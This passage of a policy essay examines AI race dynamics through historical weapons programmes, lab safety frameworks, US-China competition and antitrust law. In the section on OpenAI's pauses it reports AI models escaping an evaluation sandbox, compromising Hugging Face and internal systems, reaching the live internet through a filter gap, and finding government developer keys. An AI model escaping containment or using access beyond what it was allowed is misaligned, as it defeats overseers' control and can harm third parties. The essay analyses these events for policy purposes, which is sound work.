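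The Soviet government expanded its programme instead. It soon set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that concealed weapons research, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their own programme. They were wrong, but the convention gave them no way to check, and the belief also justified their work.

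Western governments had an early warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

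This is the best evidence for premise 2 among the four cases, because the United States held back and the Soviet Union raced anyway. But the United States seems to have lost little by holding back. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union could not openly threaten anyone with an arsenal it denied having. Holding back can be reasonable even if a rival races, as long as the weapon adds little to what a country already has.

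### Why alarm outlasts the evidence

American officials overestimated the German bomb programme and the Soviet missile force, but they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came and were slow to see the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A government that ignored every alarming estimate would therefore also make serious mistakes.

Overestimates are harder to correct, however, once a government has acted on them. Officials can expect more blame for missing a real threat than for preparing for an imaginary one, which they can defend as prudent. Groves required near-proof that no German bomb existed, which intelligence could hardly supply before Germany's defeat. A large project also acquires staff, factories and new purposes, which give the people running it reasons to continue even when the original threat disappears.

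Being able to see what a rival is doing also affects whether agreements last. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere without any inspections, relying on the kind of detection from outside that Fermi and Rabi had in mind. Bundy still cited the ban as a working agreement almost 20 years later. The biological weapons ban had no comparable means of detection. But the test ban was also easier to keep, because the parties could continue testing underground.

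### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments ran all four of these weapons programmes and could have ended them by order, whereas private companies build and sell the most capable AI systems. If intelligence agencies discovered that China had abandoned AGI, American developers would still have reason to continue, because they have customers and investors and compete with one another. A centralised government project would change who is in charge of development, but not the commercial demand for AI.

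AI's civilian uses also give countries more to lose from restraint. The General Advisory Committee stressed that the hydrogen bomb had no known nonmilitary applications, so giving it up would not have hurt the economy. A country that gave up advanced AI might lose economic growth and medical research as well as military power. A ban on military AI alone would be hard to check, because armies and businesses use the same general-purpose models.

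A trained AI model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about American hydrogen bomb research, but the design didn't work, and Soviet scientists needed years to develop their own. Someone who steals a finished AI model can use it immediately if they have enough chips. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), three researchers at Los Alamos write that preventing access to the insights AI offers seems impossible at the moment, partly because open models are not far behind the leading ones. Easy copying weakens one motive for racing, but it puts dangerous capabilities within reach of small groups that arms control between two superpowers would not restrain.

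It is also hard to define in advance which AI capability an agreement should forbid, because AI improves gradually and has no equivalent of a nuclear test. An exaggerated estimate of a rival's AI could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did, because satellite photographs would not show what the rival's models can do.

Commercial demand, the benefits lost by holding back and the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress all make an AI race more likely and harder to stop. Critics of the nuclear analogy can still use the differences between AI and nuclear weapons to argue that AI is not a weapon and that its development need not become an arms race. Of the differences discussed so far, though, only easy copying gives a competitor much reason to hurry less, and even then a company may rush to sell its model before others can match it.

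The possibility of losing control is a stronger reason for caution. Nuclear weapons need human operators, as AI Frontiers points out, whereas a superintelligence would act autonomously. Generous and colleagues add that a powerful AI outside human control might be impossible to deter. The builder therefore has a reason to slow down even if its rival keeps going. Before the first atomic test, calculations had largely dispelled the fear that it would ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no calculation that could dispel the fear of losing control. None of the four cases shows how a government would behave if it seriously feared its own project.

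## How AI companies have behaved under competition

The leading AI companies say they are worried about what they are building, and several have published rules for when they would hold a system back. These safety frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own, so changes to them are some evidence of what a company will give up when rivals are close. The companies' actions are better evidence, especially the two occasions in 2026 when OpenAI stopped training some of its models. But most of what outsiders know about those pauses comes from OpenAI.

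### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to release a model with a High capability until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

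In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it may adjust its own safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

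The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little danger, so the company releasing it can truthfully say it is making little difference. The duty to stay more protective than the rival sets a limit, but that limit depends on the rival's standard. If every company followed the same rule, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all the others.

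Google DeepMind also said in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

Anthropic has changed its policy more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. From 2024 a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy that dropped the commitment to pause.

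Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a shorter explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

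This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety promise, because the company said so itself. But Anthropic was acting on a forecast that a careful developer would pause while careless ones pressed on. The policy says this had not yet happened. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments, though he thought it more honest to drop them openly than to break them quietly later.

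In place of the old promise, Anthropic makes three that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
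| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety measures, and to delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation people usually mean by a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). But it hasn't promised to pause in those situations, so a rival can't rely on it to do so.

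The first promise is close to a written version of premise 3, that a leader can use its lead for safety. It may rarely apply. Anthropic would need clear evidence about models its rivals have not released, and it admits that it will often lack this information. The bar for "highly capable" is also high. A model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if AI does much of the research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress from rising.

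### Testing time and safety staff

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with a new model, while GPT-4's testers had six months.

Competition would be expected to shorten reviews, but shorter reviews could have other causes. The updated framework included automated tests, which can run far more checks in a day than people can, and a modest update may need less testing than a new generation of models. But some faults only appear after people have worked with a model for weeks, and more automation won't necessarily find them sooner. A record of when testers discovered each serious problem would show how much the shorter reviews missed.

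Changes among OpenAI's safety staff are also hard to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Such changes could affect how well a safety framework is applied, but neither report shows that competition caused them.

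### The pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, as its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains, but nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. The company was not monitoring the model that escaped because, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

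OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then decided case by case what work could resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

OpenAI announced its first pause in training on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The announcement gives no start date for the two weeks, but an Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), places the halt in July.

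OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. This is less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power, because the company doesn't monitor everything. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. If the system flags dangerous activity, staff must pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune (2026).

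On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards. It released the model that month. OpenAI's framework therefore seems to have affected how the company handled Astra, but OpenAI still released the model less than two months after suspecting it had a Critical capability.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case (a structured argument that the training was safe) had relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI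 stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider halt may have been shorter, since Condon writes that OpenAI decided on it only hours after a disclosure on 25 September about its agents' behaviour on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. Public embarrassment may therefore have influenced the decision, although the company said the reason was the failure of its network controls.

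### Whether rivals slowed

Anthropic did not join the August pause. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its own models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Axios concluded that both companies were taking precautions but neither was stopping.

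Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns about a developer that pauses while others move ahead. A mild version of this happened in August, when Anthropic moved ahead during a rival's delay. Anthropic could argue that it had strong safeguards and nothing comparable to fix. Outsiders couldn't check this well enough to tell whether Anthropic was justified in continuing or was taking advantage of the delay.

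A competitor would also have found these pauses hard to match. OpenAI apparently announced the first after its two weeks were over. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after the second ended. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on each company quickly seeing what the other is doing. Public announcements came too late for that, though rivals may have had better information than the press.

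Commercial pressure can favour caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Competing for cautious researchers gives a company a reason to be careful. So does preparing to sell shares to the public, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work without being forced to. But both were short and came after something had gone wrong. Stopping because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared is harder, and the teams in Intelligence Rising refused to do it even when the facilitator offered them the chance. OpenAI's largest training run comes closest to this, because the company held it back while gathering evidence that the model would behave as intended. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have stopped for longer,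 or started monitoring sooner, without competitors.

OpenAI expects to pause again. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a company enforced such a rule, it would stop any run that no one could justify, without waiting for an accident.

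### The call for pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to IFP, an innovation policy think tank, the letter rests on three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address them.

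The letter doesn't defend these claims in detail, so IFP checked them. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR is that AI will do more than 99 percent of research tasks by 2032. But in August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI's capabilities. IFP considers the first claim uncertain but supported by data, and says the other two depend more on qualitative arguments.

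The letter is more credible than a similar appeal from outsiders because its signatories know more about unreleased models than almost anyone else, and many would probably lose money if their employers fell behind. But they asked the government to develop tools for a slowdown, which is a much smaller sacrifice for their employers than slowing down immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Amodei called for slower development in a September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In the second part of the essay, in November, Amodei still opposed a general pause but proposed legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using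 a much stronger model to help build the next one.

OpenAI also favours a role for government. In its paper on cyber defence, OpenAI describes pacing as a combination of collective action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives. It promised to make specific proposals later.

A chief executive can support pacing without accepting any particular limit, because the word is vague. IFP points out that even "paced" automated research could still improve AI much faster than today's research does. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be a real limit, and several times longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. Support for a specific rule like this would be better evidence of a company's intentions than support for the general idea.

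Axios reported in December that David Sacks, by then an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation for their own benefit. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. This suspicion is reasonable because a large company can afford assessments and audits more easily than a challenger. In its policy, Anthropic says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. That would help most start-ups, but a company just reaching the frontier would still face the full cost, and a rule that slowed every developer equally would keep it behind.

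The charge is about who would profit from the rules, so it could be correct even if the danger is real. Whether it is correct depends largely on who could block a training run and whether a challenger would be treated the same as Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Antitrust law

In Gan's model, a common rule on speed makes the companies better off because each can slow down without losing ground to the others. But if the companies agreed on such a rule themselves, they would look a lot like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could be one. A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did, avoids this problem because it makes no agreement with its competitors.

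A concern for safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by members by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry should take the matter to Congress.

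On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Similar statements don't prove an agreement by themselves, and competitors are generally allowed to lobby the government together. But resolving the trust dilemma requires leaders to assure each other that they will slow down if the others do, and saying so publicly is close to what an antitrust plaintiff looks for.

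Antitrust law also makes it harder for companies to check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports showing rivals what a company has built but not released, but antitrust lawyers usually warn competitors against sharing plans for future products. An outside evaluator could reduce the conflict by inspecting each company's models and telling the others only whether that company had stayed within an agreed limit, though the limit itself would still be an agreement between competitors and could raise antitrust concerns.

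According to the same Associated Press report, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance could specify which conversations are safe, such as warnings about a newly discovered way for agents to escape a test environment, without creating a broad exemption that companies could use to hide ordinary collusion. However, a regulator's guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and customers brought the September suit. A law that set the pace of development would remove the need for an agreement among companies, which is one advantage of Amodei's November plan over voluntary restraint.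 But an American law could not make developers in China slow down.

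## How the United States and China have behaved

An American limit on the pace of AI development would hurt the United States much more if China were racing to build AGI than if it mainly wanted to use existing AI in factories and hospitals. The public record fits the second description better, but it includes little evidence from the Chinese side, and a shortage of chips may partly explain China's apparent focus on using existing AI.

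### What China is trying to do

China's main policy for spreading AI is "AI Plus", which promotes its use in existing sectors such as manufacturing, healthcare and information technology. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought "good enough" systems could bring China large economic and strategic gains if they were cheap and widely used. A Harvard research summary also describes China's priority as deploying AI across the physical economy, where the country already has scale. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The New York Times that China is "running a different kind of race" (Culbreth, 2026, *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*).

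China may emphasise adoption partly because it has far less computing power for AI than the United States, and it might change its priorities if it had more chips. Spending on data centres doesn't show whether China is prioritising adoption or frontier development, because the same data centre can train a frontier model or run software for factories.

The speakers at the meeting relied on public information about China. They noted a few leading firms, mostly private, drive Chinese AI, so a government plan doesn't show what those firms aim to do. Some saw signs of growing concern about advanced AI among Chinese leaders, including high-level discussions with prominent American scientists. But they described nothing like the crash programme in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise.

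Official Chinese statements present AI as something to share. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the state-run news site 中国经济网, urged both countries to give up zero-sum thinking and keep AI under human control. The risks it named first were disinformation, privacy leaks, biased algorithms and malicious use, none of which requires AGI. These statements are weak evidence of China's intentions, since a country short of chips would oppose blocs and trade barriers whatever its plans.

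### What the United States means by winning

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* said that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but that the bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large organisations, rather than a lack of models. It called for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It also asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption by the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries, and to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

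The administration describes what is at stake in mostly commercial terms. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", it wrote, in a passage quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. This is closer to David Sacks's definition of winning by market share than to Aschenbrenner's expectation of military dominance. The two governments' stated aims therefore overlap more than the contrast between AGI and adoption suggests.

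Officials often speak as if there were one race. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain, and Senator Jim Banks called the contest a moral race. Quaggin (2026), in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, does not report any of them saying what winning would mean.

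President Trump's tone on the dangers of AI changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, October 2026). The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general; Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026).

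Trump moved from denying the danger to accepting that someone should manage it, but he still judged safety rules by their effect on the American lead. That makes American restraint depend partly on what China does. If Beijing reasons the same way, each government is treating the other's choices as fixed when they depend on its own, which is the mistake in premise 2.

### How far behind China is

In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months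 behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

This kind of lag is usually the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current score. If a closed model first scored 70 in September and an open-weight model scores 70 in December, the lag is three months.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different skills. A general index averages many tests, and the leaders may already be near the maximum score on the easier ones, which makes a follower look close. Breaking into a computer network takes a long series of correct steps, so small weaknesses add up. A developer that trains its model on a better model's answers may also find it easier to copy short answers than long stretches of independent work.

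The date of an estimate also matters, because a single release can shorten the lag overnight and these estimates were made seven weeks apart. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind the best American model on the day it appears. If nobody else releases anything comparable, the lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six. Estimates of three months and six months could then both be right if they were made at different points in the cycle.

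Both figures compare models that anyone can download with closed models that anyone can use, so they compare the two countries only indirectly. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may be holding some back as well. A lag in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is, since three months cover more progress when AI is improving faster. Still, three months is far short of the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to have.

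### Controls on chips and models

American export controls are meant to lengthen the lead by limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers. Developers need advanced chips to train models and to run them for customers, so a shortage should slow both research and sales. In November Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

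Both governments' decisions on the H200 make more sense in a long industrial contest than in a short race. In a long contest, the United States would want to keep some sales, and China would want to stop depending on a supplier that could cut it off. If they thought that a few months' lead would decide the balance of power, Washington would have little reason to license the chip at all, and Beijing would want as many as it could get. China's low orders also make it hard to tell how much the sales controls are holding it back, because some of the shortage may be Beijing's own choice.

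Chinese developers do want computing power, however, and have rented it from data centres abroad, where they can use Nvidia chips without importing them. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

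The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect. The most specific forecast comes from unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. In the example above, with releases a year apart, the lag would range from three to 15 months and average nine months instead of six. That would be a real gain for the United States, but the estimate assumes that no other Chinese developer narrows the lag between Moonshot's releases and that Moonshot's new models are no further behind when they appear.

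China has proposed export controls of its own. On 16 October its commerce ministry published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. In *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), AsiaOne reported that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies in the draft in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

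The draft gives Beijing a way to keep its best models in China if it decides that they are too valuable to share. The lenient treatment of open-source releases suggests that Beijing hasn't decided this yet. A state trying to win a lasting monopoly on AGI would probably stop its companies from publishing their strongest models, so stricter rules on open-source releases would be an early sign that China's strategy had shifted.

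### Open models and copying

Chinese models are already common in American business. The Republican chairs of two House committees cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples in a report published on 20 November. Companies use the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

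A downloaded Chinese model poses different security risks from a Chinese website. A company can run the model on its own computers, so its data need not go to China. The administration noted in its Action Plan that open models suit organisations whose data is too sensitive to send to an outside vendor. The remaining dangers are hidden faults in the model and dependence on a foreign supplier for the next version.

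The administration also wrote that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value". By that measure China is doing well, even though its models trail American ones overall. As of December 2026, the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one. The American lead in closed models doesn't win customers who want a model they can own and modify.

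The gap is relevant to premise 4, the premise that racing widens the lead and that theft or copying does not erase it. American developers have had far more computing power, yet their public lead on general benchmarks is about three months. Followers can catch up by doing good work of their own, reading published research, distilling leading models or stealing a finished model. The benchmarks don't measure how much each of these has contributed.

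If China is catching up mostly by copying, faster American progress also speeds up China, and premise 4 fails unless companies become much better at protecting their models. If Chinese researchers are mostly making their own advances, better security won't lengthen the lead much, and chips matter more. Either way, speed alone has not produced a long lead. But benchmarks compare public models, and a company that used its best system only internally could be further ahead than they show.

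### A marathon, or five races

If a country's lead at the frontier is short, using AI well may matter more than inventing it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) proposes preparing for a "diffusion marathon", a long contest over how widely each economy adopts AI, rather than a sprint that the first country to reach AGI wins within a few years. In his book on technology and great powers, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that leadership has depended less on inventing new technologies than on spreading them (Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025)).

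Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity to spread technology (Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). AI Plus could therefore be an attempt to fix this weakness, and announcing a policy of adoption doesn't guarantee that the government will achieve it.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper from July, builds on Ding's marathon metaphor and on the five races described by Kahl and Mitre and by Joel Predd. The table shows what the United States and China have done in each race.

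| Race | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developing AGI | American companies lead; the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind on general benchmarks |
| Adopting AI in the economy | The centre of Chinese policy; Washington considers slow adoption its own bottleneck |
| Shaping the global AI ecosystem | Chinese open-weight models are spreading, even in American firms; Washington is signing supply-chain agreements with other countries |
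| Using AI in the military and intelligence services | Mostly secret on both sides |
| Avoiding a race to the bottom on safety | Talks and an agreed channel for incidents, but no joint limit on development |

Jackson's main addition is to count the costs of AI as well as its benefits. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. Over many years, the winner of the sprint would gain benefits but also suffer losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. The difference between those benefits and losses is what matters in the long run.

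A made-up example shows how a country that adopts advanced AI later could overtake one that adopts it earlier. Two countries each gain 100 points a year from advanced AI. The first starts a year earlier but loses 40 points a year to accidents, for a net gain of 60. The second loses only 20, for a net gain of 80. Four years after the first country started, both have 240 points, and from then on the second is ahead. In this contest, spending on safety is a way to compete, whereas in most models of a sprint it reduces a developer's lead.

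Jackson limits his argument to futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe. The argument would fail if the first country used its year's lead to disarm the second, or if self-improving AI made the early gains compound. It is also less convincing for cybersecurity, where a country can use a better model against a rival at once, without waiting for its economy to adopt AI. The open-weight lag is also longest in cybersecurity, so the leading country may have its most useful short-term advantage there.

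### What the talks produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and were due to meet again in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists trade arrangements and better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings. Disputes over chips remained unresolved.

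In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that week, they agreed to set up the incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one says "SI" where the Chinese one says "AI". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

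In October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster, described what the next round might cover. The two countries would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side did not (玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described similar but more modest expectations. He hoped to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

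After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that rivalry over AI would not affect this agreement. He first described it as covering "any military decisions", but then as a ban on launching major operations without a person involved. The second version would let machines take smaller actions on their own, which could escalate a conflict before anyone intervened. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

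On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as planned for that month. Abiri wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would be the first to affect how companies build AI, since those announced so far deal with warnings and military use.

Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting distinguished between escalation through AI and escalation over AI. The first includes crises that automated systems make worse. In the second, a state takes drastic action to gain a technological lead or block a rival's. The incident channel and the military agreement address the first danger but do little about the second, which depends on chips, secrecy and the fear of falling behind.

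The channel could still help in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where nobody knew at first whether China, terrorists or an escaped AI was responsible for an attack. A prompt message from Beijing or Washington might prevent a wrong guess, if the other side believed it. But a government can only report an escape it knows about, and the company that built the model will probably find out first.

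## Governments and AI companies: access, bargaining and control

A government that wants to know what a new AI model can do has to ask the company that built it or wait for its release. Governments want access early enough to prepare for a model's dangers. They also want to influence when companies release models and to whom, and to use models in war. Companies want government contracts, electricity, advanced chips, protection from foreign theft and freedom to sell what they build. Governments have the stronger bargaining position, at least while several companies have models of similar quality. A government that can't agree with one developer can often turn to another, but only the government can grant a developer an export licence or share secret intelligence about hackers.

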